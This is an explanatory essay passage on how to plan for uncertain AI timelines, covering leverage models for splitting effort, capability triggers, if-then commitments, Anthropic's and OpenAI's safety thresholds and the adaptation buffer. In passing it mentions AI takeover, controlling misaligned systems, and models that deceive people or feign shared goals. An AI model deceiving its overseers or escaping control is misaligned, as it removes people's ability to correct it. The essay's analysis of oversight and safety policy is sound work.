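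One way to find options of that last kind is to ask people with very different timelines what they would do. In April 2025, the same month *AI 2027* appeared, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay arguing that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought together the groups behind the two publications, and in November 2025 they and Carlini wrote a joint statement of what they agree on, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

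They disagree about dates. The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well, but faster and more cheaply. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to do many jobs better than the best AI for at least the next 50 years.

Nevertheless, both sides support these measures:

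- The developers of the most advanced systems should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test the systems during training and at the end of it.
- Governments should strengthen protections for whistleblowers and for independent researchers who study AI safety.
- Governments should hire enough technical experts to follow what the industry is doing.
- Nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
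- Researchers should work on aligning AI with human values, and also on ways to control systems that turn out not to be aligned.
- Governments should watch for any company that is rapidly improving its AI in secret.

These could be worthwhile on both views. If AI is about to improve very quickly, auditors may be among the few outsiders who find out in time. If it improves slowly, they will still catch faults in products that millions of people use. The signatories' forecasts have also changed without weakening the case for auditors. After publishing the scenario, the three *AI 2027* authors moved their medians later by two to four years, but their group has since moved its forecasts sharply earlier.

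The list also overlaps with CFG's, which includes government expertise and safety research. The overlap mildly supports both lists because the two groups used different methods, though they had probably read many of the same things. Neither group included anyone who thinks that regulating AI does more harm than good, and someone with that view might reject half the list.

The two sides accept some of the measures for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of AI safety to come from controls on how people use AI. The *AI 2027* authors agree for weaker systems, but they expect such controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman, so they consider alignment essential. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six of the other side's theses, including the claim that we shouldn't prepare for risks that aren't immediate enough.

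That last disagreement affects how much each side would want to spend. The statement in Asterisk calls investment in alignment research important but gives no amount. Someone who expects superintelligence in the early 2030s might want a government to spend tens of billions on it, while someone who expects decades of gradual change might think a few hundred million was plenty. Keeping AI away from nuclear weapons gives up little if progress stalls, so people can agree on it without agreeing on a date. A five-year halt to training larger models would give up a great deal, and whether it was worth it would depend on how likely dangerous AI was within those five years.

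## Should effort go mainly to the case where AI comes soon?

A foundation could accept that human-level AI may arrive at almost any time in the next few decades and still spend most of its money preparing for it to arrive within three years. This would make sense if the money did much more good in that case. Leverage is how much good a unit of effort does if a given timeline is correct. The expected value of effort depends on leverage as well as probability, so an unlikely timeline can deserve most of the effort.

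### The argument for acting as if AI is near

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this case in a reply to *Broad timelines*, Toby Ord's essay in favour of wide forecasts. He agreed with much of the essay but thought that most people should focus on short timelines, where he sees more leverage for several reasons:

- Few people will have worked on the problem by the time AI arrives, so each of them counts for more.
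- Less will have changed by then, so it is easier to aim the work at the right systems, companies and officials.
- The danger is greater, and he thinks most kinds of effort achieve more when there is more danger to remove.
- People tend to think more practically about next year than about 2045.

Greenblatt doesn't consider short timelines unlikely either. He gave about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He also expects work aimed at short timelines to stay fairly useful if AI comes late, and thinks work aimed at long timelines would be less useful if AI comes soon.

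Another argument is that people should start with the work that would be needed if AI comes soon, because only those working now could do it in time. If AI comes late, there will be years to do the rest. This argument holds whatever one thinks about how dangerous AI is, as long as AI might come soon and the other work can wait.

But some of the other work can't wait. If it takes ten years to train a generation of researchers, or to build trust between Chinese and American scientists, work that starts in 2030 won't be done until 2040.

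### Dividing a budget

Suppose a community gives AI a 30% chance of coming soon and a 70% chance of coming late, and thinks a unit of effort does twice as much good if AI comes soon (a leverage of 2). Each unit spent preparing for AI to come soon is then worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and each unit spent preparing for it to come late is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. If each unit does as much good as the one before, all the effort should go to the late case. But if the leverage is 3, a unit spent on the early case is worth 0.9, and all the effort should go there instead. The switch happens at a leverage of about 2.3, and nobody can measure leverage precisely enough to be sure which side of that they are on.

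Returns usually diminish, though, because the first researcher on a neglected problem can make the easiest discoveries. A common assumption is that they are logarithmic, so that each doubling of effort adds the same amount of good. If s is the share of the budget that goes to the short case, the expected value is

0.6 × ln(s) + 0.7 × ln(1 − s)

A little extra effort then adds value at a rate of 0.6/s in the short case and 0.7/(1 − s) in the long one. Whenever those rates differ, the community can gain by moving effort towards the higher one, so at the best split they are equal:

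0.6 / s = 0.7 / (1 − s)

Each case gets a share in proportion to its probability multiplied by its leverage. This gives s = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.7), or about 46%. With a leverage of 3, s is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%.

The table adds an intermediate assumption, under which four times the effort does twice the good.

| How returns behave | Best share for the short case, leverage 2 | Best share for the short case, leverage 3 |
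|---|---|---|
| They don't diminish | 0% | 100% |
| Square root | 42% | 62% |
| Logarithmic | 46% | 56% |

If returns are logarithmic, two people whose estimates of leverage differ by half would disagree about where to put only a tenth of the budget. A large change in the forecast matters more. If the chance that AI comes soon rises from 30% to 50%, with leverage still at 2, the best share of the budget for that case rises from 46% to 67%.

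The logarithm guarantees that both cases get some money, because ln(s) falls without limit as s approaches zero. We therefore can't use the formula to show that both cases deserve money, since choosing a logarithm already assumes it.

It also leaves out what other people will do later. Suppose that short timelines have no extra leverage, and that if AI comes late, others will in the meantime put three times today's budget into the long case. The expected value is now 0.3 × ln(s) + 0.7 × ln(4 − s). Even when all of today's budget goes to the short case, extra effort there adds value at a rate of 0.3, compared with 0.7/3, or about 0.23, for the long case. So all of today's budget should go to the short case, although it is less likely.

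This is the numerical version of the argument about order, and it fails to the extent that later work can't replace work done now. It is also easy to count the same advantage twice. Someone who set the leverage at 2 because few people will have prepared for an early arrival has already allowed for the later work, and shouldn't add it again.

### Earlier advice on timing

In 2014 Ord had given nearly the opposite advice, in an essay for the Global Priorities Project about when to work on existential risks (threats of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). He argued that people see the near future more clearly than the distant future. Someone who spends a decade making AI safer may find that she worked on the wrong kind of AI, or that mainstream researchers would have solved her problem anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than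 a tenth as much as the same research done later.

Other work is worth more if done early. It is easier to change a movement's direction before it has built up the wrong kind of expertise, and skills are useful for longer if people learn them young. Growth compounds, so an hour spent recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Research that has to happen in sequence also needs an early start, though Ord wasn't sure how early. He therefore recommended putting more effort into steering and growing the movement over the next decade, and more into direct research after that.

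He relied on surveys that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. The decade he set aside for growth is now over, and his own median estimate is that transformative AI is about twelve years away. By his 2014 reasoning, people should now be doing much more direct research than they did then, even if they don't expect AI in the next few years.

One reader of the essay pointed out that if AI might arrive in either 10 or 50 years, and most safety research would happen after year 20, early research would make up a larger share of the total in the 10-year case. Another replied that this advantage cancels out, because early researchers make the easy discoveries and leave harder ones for later researchers. But that is true only if later researchers start before AI arrives, and in the 10-year case they would be too late to make the easy discoveries themselves.

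Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, put that disagreement into a model. He compared a little extra work on the problem of AI that comes within 20 years (S) with a little extra work on AI that comes in the 50 years after that (L). With logarithmic returns, the value of extra work is proportional to 1 divided by all the work the problem will have received before the deadline. The value of work on S relative to work on L is then

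[p(S) / p(L)] × [n(S) / n(L)] × [r(L) / r(S)]

where p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how well today's work fits it, and r is the total work it will receive. He asked a few colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. At the median, they thought AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, that today's work fitted the soon problem 1.5 times as well, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work on the less likely case was more than three times as valuable.

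His second model assumes that work attracts more work. If the total grows exponentially, someone who raises it by 1% today will also have raised it by 1% on any later date. Logarithmic returns make that 1% worth the same whenever the deadline falls, so what counts is how large a percentage one unit of work adds. It adds more where people have done less so far. The ratio becomes

[p(S) / p(L)] × [h(L) / h(S)]

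where h is past work. The median estimate was that the later problem had already received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. On this model, work on the later problem is about half again as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that the two kinds of work had broadly similar value, with a weak case for doing more on early arrival. The estimates are too rough to support a stronger conclusion. His colleagues' answers about future work ranged from 1.4 to 30 times as much, and changing that number alone moves the first model's result from about 0.5 to about 10. He also warned that the results depended quite a bit on the assumption of logarithmic returns.

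If we replace the 0.22 with the 0.3 and 0.7 from the budget example, the models give 6.4 and 1.3, and both results favour early arrival. This comparison is loose because his "soon" ran until 2035. The amounts of past work have also changed since 2015. If they are now equal for the two problems, the second model gives 0.43, which favours the later problem again.

### The value of what is saved

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, accepts that short timelines are more neglected and riskier, but adds that preventing an AI takeover does more good if the future that follows is a good one, which the earlier models left out. The value of such work is therefore the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover.

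They compare three dates for AI that fully automates AI research: the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045. To estimate how good each future would be, they multiply the chances of avoiding four failures: a group of fewer than 20 people controlling nearly everything, some other catastrophe, power going to people whose values aren't good enough, and people with good values failing to think well or to strike bargains with others. For 2027, Taylor puts these chances at 0.76, 0.97, 0.57 and 0.50, which multiply to about 0.21 on a scale where 1 is the best achievable future.

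| Value of the future without an AI takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor is three to five times as optimistic as MacAskill, but both give 2035 the highest value. They think a sudden takeoff in 2027 would make it easier for a few people to seize power, and that by 2045 authoritarian governments, especially China's, would probably have more influence over AI.

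By these figures, a future saved in 2035 is worth about 30 to 50% more than one saved in 2027. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in 2035 would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027. That isn't a large difference, and Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well manage the larger cut. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in so little time. If AI comes later and takeoff is slower, they might also be able to pay for large numbers of human-level AI workers to do safety research.

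These comparisons cover leverage but not how likely each date is. A researcher who thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027 would need to reduce the risk by 2.6 to 3.1 times as much in 2027 as in 2035 to justify focusing on the earlier date.

The note gives different advice for work that would improve a future without an AI takeover, such as making coups harder. That work is wasted if AI takes over, and its authors think takeover is less likely on longer timelines. They tentatively recommend aiming this work at dates around 2045.

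The numbers come from multiplying guesses together. Taylor and MacAskill say that on another day they might have estimated that the future would be most valuable if AI came early. But someone who disputes every figure can still accept that the value of preventing a takeover depends on what happens afterwards.

Their argument also relies on the growth of the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety. They put its past growth at 10 to 25% a year. At 20%, the community would be about five times as large in 2035 as in 2026. Today's researchers would then have less to add if AI comes late, but growth also makes recruiting someone today more valuable.

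The movement's funds can also shrink. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a later model in the same tradition, estimated that they had grown by about 37% a year from 2015 to 2021, to about $46 billion. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a copy of Forethought's note with fuller footnotes, points out that $16.5 billion of that came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and that without it the growth was 24% a year. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Anyone who had been saving the $46 billion in case AI came late would have lost more than a third of it.

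### How dangerous you think AI is

In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney gives optimists a reason to focus on AI coming early and pessimists a reason to focus on it coming late. If you expect AI to go well in most cases, the exceptions are probably those where it comes unusually early, so it makes sense to work on those. If you expect it to go badly, your best hope is probably that it comes late, which is a reason to work on making the most of that case.

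Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both give AI a 30% chance of coming soon. The optimist puts the risk of disaster at 30% if AI comes soon and 5% if it comes late, so about 72% of her total risk lies in the case where it comes soon. The pessimist puts the risk at 99% if AI comes soon and 70% if it comes late, so about 99% of his total chance of survival lies in the case where it comes late.

We can calculate leverage from these risks if we assume that a small unit of effort reduces the odds of disaster by a fixed proportion. It then reduces a risk r by an amount proportional to r × (1 − r), which is largest when r is 50%. For the optimist, effort reduces risk about 4.4 times as much in the short case as in the long one (0.3 × 0.7 against 0.05 × 0.95). For the pessimist, it reduces risk about a twentieth as much in the short case as in the long one. Under this assumption, Greenblatt's claim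 that riskier situations offer more leverage holds only for risks up to 50%, and he acknowledges that the claim depends on his views about risk.

Delaney also argues that we can predict an early arrival better, and that it is easier to switch from short-term plans to long-term ones than the reverse. In favor of focusing on longer timelines, he notes that many people in the field are young and will have more influence in ten years, and that the present American administration may be unusually unwilling to regulate AI. He concludes that the reasons for focusing on short timelines are a bit stronger, and suggests acting on the 30th percentile of one's forecast.

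The 30th percentile of Ord's forecast falls somewhere between 2031 and 2038, so he could follow Delaney's advice without acting as if AI will arrive next year, and could still begin many five-year projects.

The table combines Forethought's and Delaney's suggestions about which work suits which date.

| If AI comes | Work that suits it | Who is well placed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 2027 | Detailed plans using today's safety techniques, and policy work inside AI companies | Experts already in those jobs |
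| Around 2035 | New organisations, outreach to students, and support for candidates for junior political office | Funders, and people early in their careers |
| Around 2045 | AI safety in China, and protecting society from failures other than takeover | People who can build relationships and institutions over decades |

Some work appears in no single row. Delaney thinks that influencing US government policy matters on nearly every timeline.

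### One person's bet and a community's

A single researcher adds so little to a field that her work hardly changes its returns. She can therefore put all her effort into whichever case it would help more, while the community as a whole should split its effort. In the budget example, with a leverage of 2, suppose that 60% of the community's effort already goes to the short case. Extra effort there adds value at a rate of 0.6/0.6 = 1, and extra effort on the long case at 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, so she should work on the long case. If only 30% went to the short case, the rates would be 2 and 1, and she should work on the short case instead, even though her forecast is the same.

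Specialising also helps people do better work. Suppose each of ten researchers can produce one unit of work on one case, or 0.4 units on each if they divide their time. If five specialise in each case, the group produces five units on each. If all ten divide their time, it produces four on each.

Cotton-Barratt recommended separate efforts of this kind over searching for one strategy that handles both cases well. Ord gives similar advice in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026). He grants that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but he objects to telling everyone to choose projects that pay off within a year or two. He thinks people who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should take it.

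But people can balance a portfolio only if they know what is already in it, and nobody seems to have measured how the field's effort divides between timelines. Ord suspects that people working on AI risk already lean heavily towards early arrival. Another reply to *Broad timelines* disagrees, arguing that too few people are trying to delay powerful AI, and that research on problems other than alignment almost never explains how anyone would solve them if AI came soon. If a thousand people read the same persuasive essay and each separately decides to work on short timelines, the community will have concentrated a great deal of effort there without anyone having chosen that overall balance.

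### When a bet on short timelines is wrong

On the forum page *All of Benjamin_Todd's Comments + Replies*, someone who gives career advice through the campaign group PauseAI says some people consider a doctorate "ruled out" because they expect AI to come too soon. The adviser thinks they are forgetting what they could do before they graduate, since a doctoral student has some authority, a flexible timetable, often an income, and a campus full of students to organise.

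Benjamin Todd, quoted in the same exchange, says that investing in skills or building an organisation can increase a person's leverage about tenfold. If so, the slow path would have the higher expected value as long as the chance of being too late was below 90%. But tenfold is a rough estimate of what is possible, and most doctorates probably add less.

Suppose a student turns down a doctorate in 2026 to test current AI models, and human-level AI arrives in 2040. Her results will soon be out of date, but if she starts the doctorate in 2028, she will have lost only two years and learned something useful. She does herself more harm if she keeps postponing long projects because AI always looks two years away. She may never start one, and in 2040 she will have only short projects to show and little influence. If most of her colleagues have done the same, the field will have few senior officials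 or professors when it needs them.

Governments face the same problem with investments that take a decade. Ord told Wiblin that if AI is two years away, there is no point in Europe trying to build its own, but if it is ten years away, a European or international alternative could be the most important project of all. Suppose European governments plan only for AI in two years. They sign agreements for access to American models, write emergency plans, and cancel their own laboratories and data centres. If powerful AI arrives in 2036, they will depend for it on a country that may no longer be an ally, and it will be too late to catch up.

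A government can avoid this because, unlike a student, it can do several things at once. Ord extends his volcano comparison to make this point. If the eruption may be one year away or ten, the town needs an evacuation plan, but it should also start on earthworks to divert the lava.

Expecting AI soon can also lead people to do things they would otherwise consider reckless. A company may decide that since powerful AI is coming anyway, careful people like its own staff should build it first. If the forecast was wrong, the company will have brought forward the technology it was worried about.

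A missed date can also discredit advocates, as Ord warns. Cotton-Barratt worried in 2015 that work on early arrival could do the same if it grew too large and sounded too confident, but he thought it should be possible to guard against this. If human-level AI hasn't arrived by 2031, an advocate who told legislators there was a 30% chance of it by 2030 can still go back to them, but they may refuse to meet one who told them to expect it by then.

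## Can plans be tied to what AI can do instead of to a date?

A government that doesn't know when AI will become dangerous can still decide what it will do once AI reaches a certain ability. A capability trigger is a measured ability of an AI system that sets off an action people have agreed on in advance. People have to specify the ability, a test for it and the action. The water agency that tried robust decision making did something similar when it agreed to act if the gap between supply and demand grew too large. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2050 can agree on the same trigger, because neither has to accept the other's date.

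### If-then commitments

The best-known triggers are promises by AI developers. A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain ability, and to delay releasing the model or stop developing it until they are. Karnofsky helped to develop the idea in 2023 and explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

His main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no specialist knowledge. A model meets the trigger if it could give this person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The developer could then release the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. It would also have to protect the model's weights, the numbers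 it learned in training, because anyone who steals them can undo the training that makes it refuse.

People who think this ability is imminent can expect the promise to produce safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away or will never come can expect it to require little more than the tests.

The ideal test of whether a model helps novices make a weapon would give some of them the model, give others only textbooks and a search engine, and see who succeeded, but nobody can run that experiment. Researchers could instead set volunteers laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism, though this is slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert play the part of the AI in a chat with the volunteers, to learn which steps are hardest and then test models on those. When Karnofsky wrote, most developers used much simpler tests, such as questions about chemistry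 and biology.

A model that does badly on the simple questions probably lacks the dangerous ability to replace an expert. Doing well doesn't show that a model has this ability, because answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through months of laboratory work.

A test score can also be too low, because the model would do better with different prompts or more tools, or too high, because the model had memorised similar problems. Karnofsky proposes leaving a margin, so that the developer acts when tests suggest that the ability is near.

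### A threshold for automated research

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) concerns AI that speeds up research, including research on AI itself. Anthropic will treat this threshold as crossed when it determines that a model could compress two years of AI progress into one, measured at the 2018 to 2024 pace. Such a model could very quickly bring on the other dangers in the policy.

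To prepare, the company plans to do ambitious security research, keep records of all critical development work and have AI search them for signs of trouble, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It recommends much more for the industry as a whole, saying that at this threshold every leading developer should be able to argue convincingly that even attackers backed by the most powerful states couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe.

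METR's November report shows how hard it is to tell whether a company has reached such a threshold. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace, and METR's estimates of the present pace range from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. The two measures aren't identical, since METR used a different baseline and Anthropic's threshold is about what a model could do. But if METR couldn't narrow the range further in 11 weeks inside the company, a threshold of exactly double will be hard to apply. Anthropic says it may make sense to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure.

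### How early the trigger has to be

A trigger removes the date from the plan, but we still need to know how fast AI is improving. Suppose the safeguards take 12 months to prepare and the measured ability doubles every 4 months. The ability will double three times while we prepare, an eightfold increase, so we have to start by the time it reaches one eighth of the dangerous level.

If the ability doubles every 7 months, it will double 12/7, or about 1.7, times during the work. That multiplies it by about 3.3, so we can wait until it reaches roughly three tenths of the dangerous level. In general,

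trigger level = dangerous level × 2^(−L/D)

where L is the number of months the preparation takes and D is the number of months in which the ability doubles.

Suppose we measure ability by METR's time horizon and decide that AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a skilled person a month, or about 160 working hours. To give a year's warning, the trigger should be at 20 hours if the time horizon doubles every 4 months, or at about 49 hours if it doubles every 7 months.

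If we use the wrong doubling time, the safeguards will be early or late. Someone who assumes 7 months when the doubling time is actually 4 will start at 49 hours and have less than 7 months before AI reaches the dangerous level, so the safeguards will be five months late. Someone who makes the opposite mistake will finish nine months early. Being early is usually better if the danger is serious, but running safeguards for nine months before anyone needs them might be expensive.

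Setting the trigger is still easier than forecasting a date. To forecast a date, we need to know how capable AI is now and how fast it will improve all the way to the dangerous level, which may take years to reach. The trigger only requires knowing how fast AI will improve in the last part of that period, and by then we will have seen more of the trend.

Several things can use up the margin:

- Progress may speed up. If the three doublings take 4, 3 and 2 months, we have nine months instead of 12.
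- Tests may be infrequent. If they happen every three months, AI could pass the trigger just after one of them and nobody would know until the next. To allow for this, we should plan for 15 months and set the trigger at about one thirteenth.
- The tests may underestimate the model. If its true ability is twice the measured one, we lose a whole doubling, or four months.

The table gives the trigger level as a share of the dangerous level.

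| Preparation takes | Ability doubles every 4 months | Ability doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 35% | 55% |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 30% |
| 2 years | 1.6% | 9% |
| 5 years | 0.003% | 0.3% |

For a five-year project, such as founding an institute or training researchers, the trigger would be so low that AI has probably passed it already. In the 160-hour example, with a doubling time of 4 months, the trigger would be about 18 seconds. People who want the results of such projects before AI becomes dangerous can't wait for a trigger before starting. Triggers suit work that takes months, like tightening security or moving staff from one task to another.

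### Will people agree that the time has come?

In his essay on the missing fire alarm, Yudkowsky argues against waiting for any sign at all. He starts with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Five of the eight groups of three didn't report it. Of the students seated with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% reported it. Yudkowsky thinks nobody wanted to look frightened, so each person tried to seem calm and took the others' calm as reassurance.

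He argues that a fire alarm is weak evidence of a fire. It works because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else does, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He thinks no event will do the same for AGI, because people can always explain away any particular advance. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, people learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that a computer could play chess without much general intelligence. He adds that researchers who say they will believe AGI is near once they can see how to build it will be convinced too late to prepare.

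Grace (2021) agrees with about half of his essay, but not with his account of alarms. She describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which people sitting with calm actors stayed put even though an alarm was ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, and left quickly when a person in a safety vest did. She thinks alarms work partly by waking people up, and partly because an authority has already decided that everyone should go outside.

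Grace also doubts that people usually need a single decisive event before they act. One person mentions a worry, others take it a little more seriously, someone investigates, and concern grows or fades. For example, scientists were already investigating damage to the ozone layer when the US National Academy of Sciences reported in 1976 that the evidence for the damage was strong. Several countries then banned the chemicals responsible. She accepts that fear of embarrassment slows this process and may make it too slow for AI.

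Grace's most useful point for a planner is that people build fire alarms. Long before any fire, someone decides how much smoke will set off the alarm and what everyone should do when it sounds. That person can be cautious without looking frightened. For AI, Grace similarly recommends that people choose measurable benchmarks ahead of time, get respected institutions to agree on what they mean and what precautions should follow, and publish how far AI is from reaching them.

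A trigger agreed in advance answers Yudkowsky's complaint about people who say they will start work on AI safety later. He compares them to someone who hears that aliens will land in thirty years and does nothing, without even a schedule of what to start and when. A set of triggers is such a schedule. It also doesn't require everyone to agree that AGI is near, because people who promised to follow it can act on that promise.

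But they can still argue over whether a model has passed the test and whether the promise still makes sense. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that people's standards have already slipped. It describes what someone might have promised in 2020, such as pausing AI development if models seemed to deceive people or pretended to share their goals. It argues that models have since done these things or come close, and that we should now do whatever we would have promised then.

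This is weak evidence that people break their promises, because nobody had promised to act on these triggers, and it is easy to pick out, years later, the ones that AI has met. The essay also says that we don't know which safeguards would be appropriate, so its triggers specify an ability but no action beyond stopping. Still, it gives a good reason to write triggers down now, signed and dated. Otherwise, when a model passes the test, people can tell themselves they always meant something harder.

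### The adaptation buffer

Some dangers come less from the first AI system to have an ability than from the spread of that ability to everyone. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time in between an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She thinks society should use it to prepare.

The buffer exists because training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, while matching a fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. According to Toner, something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. That makes it very hard to permanently keep people from obtaining AI with a dangerous ability, since the authorities would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers.

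Governments can use the buffer to make attacks less damaging. Toner isn't an expert on cybersecurity or biosecurity, and offers her examples only as a sketch:

- Before AI systems that are good at hacking become widely available, governments could train the operators of power grids and other infrastructure, help software companies build the newest models into their defences, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack.
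- Before AI that can help make biological weapons spreads, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, monitor outbreaks more closely and invest in vaccines that work against many viruses.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues more broadly that societies should adapt to advanced AI as well as restrict what it can do.

The buffer affects when governments have to start building defences. If an ability will take a year to spread and the defences take a year to build, governments can start when the ability first appears. If the defences take two years, they have to start a year earlier. For an ability that doubles every 4 months, that means starting when AI is at one eighth of the level they are preparing for.

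Toner suggests two ways to gain time. Developers can delay making a new ability freely available, and researchers can get better at forecasting new abilities, so that preparation starts before the first system has them. When she wrote, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

She doesn't claim the time will be long enough. Someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or several new dangers may arrive in the same two years. The idea also gives less protection against AI that people lose control of, because such a system could do harm before anyone else had a copy.

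### What happened to triggers in 2026

Anthropic had already acted on one of its triggers in May 2025. It turned on stronger protections against people who might use its models to make chemical or biological weapons, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Karnofsky, who joined the company full-time that January, describes the results in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks the policy made the models harder to trick into giving dangerous advice. Many departments had to cooperate, and the public goal gave busy people a reason to help.

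But more than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, and the tests could no longer show that the models were safe. Karnofsky calls this a grey zone and says that he and others had been wrong to imagine a single line between safe and dangerous models. The simple tests made this failure of measurement likely.

Anthropic had also set its higher thresholds by level of danger, without moving them earlier to allow for the time needed to build safeguards. People understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at those thresholds, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection that quickly without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much.

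The old policy said that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready, but the company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Anthropic explained that if one developer stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own, but it promises to stay in line with them if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so.

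A critic could say that Anthropic gave up its promise just as it was about to become hard to keep. Karnofsky, who led the revision, answers that the policy had always allowed for changes, and that he never thought one company should stop while others carried on. He also reports strong pressure to conclude that models were below the thresholds, because concluding otherwise would have required a pause. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

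His answer is a reasonable defence of the new policy, but it doesn't show that the old trigger worked. The promise was meant to hold when stopping was hard, and the company withdrew it before that happened. The main problem was that the company was unwilling to act, although the short lead time made acting harder. In his 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky had warned that voluntary commitments wouldn't stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities in the long run, and that regulation would be necessary. The pressure he describes is also a reason to have someone other than the developer decide whether a model has passed.

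Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals instead, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that these are not hard commitments. By April, Anthropic had met two of them by launching its security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data-retention rules could improve its safeguards. It replaced the first goal with more detailed ones, which is good because a company can launch a project without making anything more secure. Later in April, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, the power to approve its choice of outside reviewers. By July, the policy in force was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

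OpenAI did act when a model reached one of its thresholds. In September 2026 it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber abilities, the top level in its safety framework, and released it with restricted cyber functions. If the restrictions hold, they give defenders some of the time Toner wants. But under the version of the framework that Karnofsky described in 2024, OpenAI could not continue developing a model that was still at Critical after safeguards. The release doesn't necessarily conflict with that rule, because safeguards counted towards the score and OpenAI has since revised the framework. OpenAI was willing to act on this trigger, but measurement is still a weakness because outsiders have to take the company's word that the restrictions are strong enough.

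In May 2026, METR said that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In the earlier example, the trigger was at 20 hours if ability doubled every 4 months and at 49 hours if it doubled every 7, so METR couldn't have said reliably whether a model had passed either. Longer tasks would help, but they take time to prepare, because timing a month-long task requires a skilled person to spend about a month doing it.

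People outside the AI companies can avoid some of these problems by choosing actions they control and whose risks they can accept. The foundation from the earlier example could agree today that if independent testers report a certain score, half of next year's grants will go to testing current models instead of training researchers. Nobody else has to cooperate, and the trustees lose little if the alarm is false. Grace adds that stating a trigger in advance helps people notice when their standards are slipping. If testers report that score and the trustees start explaining why it doesn't count, they can compare their explanation with what they wrote beforehand.
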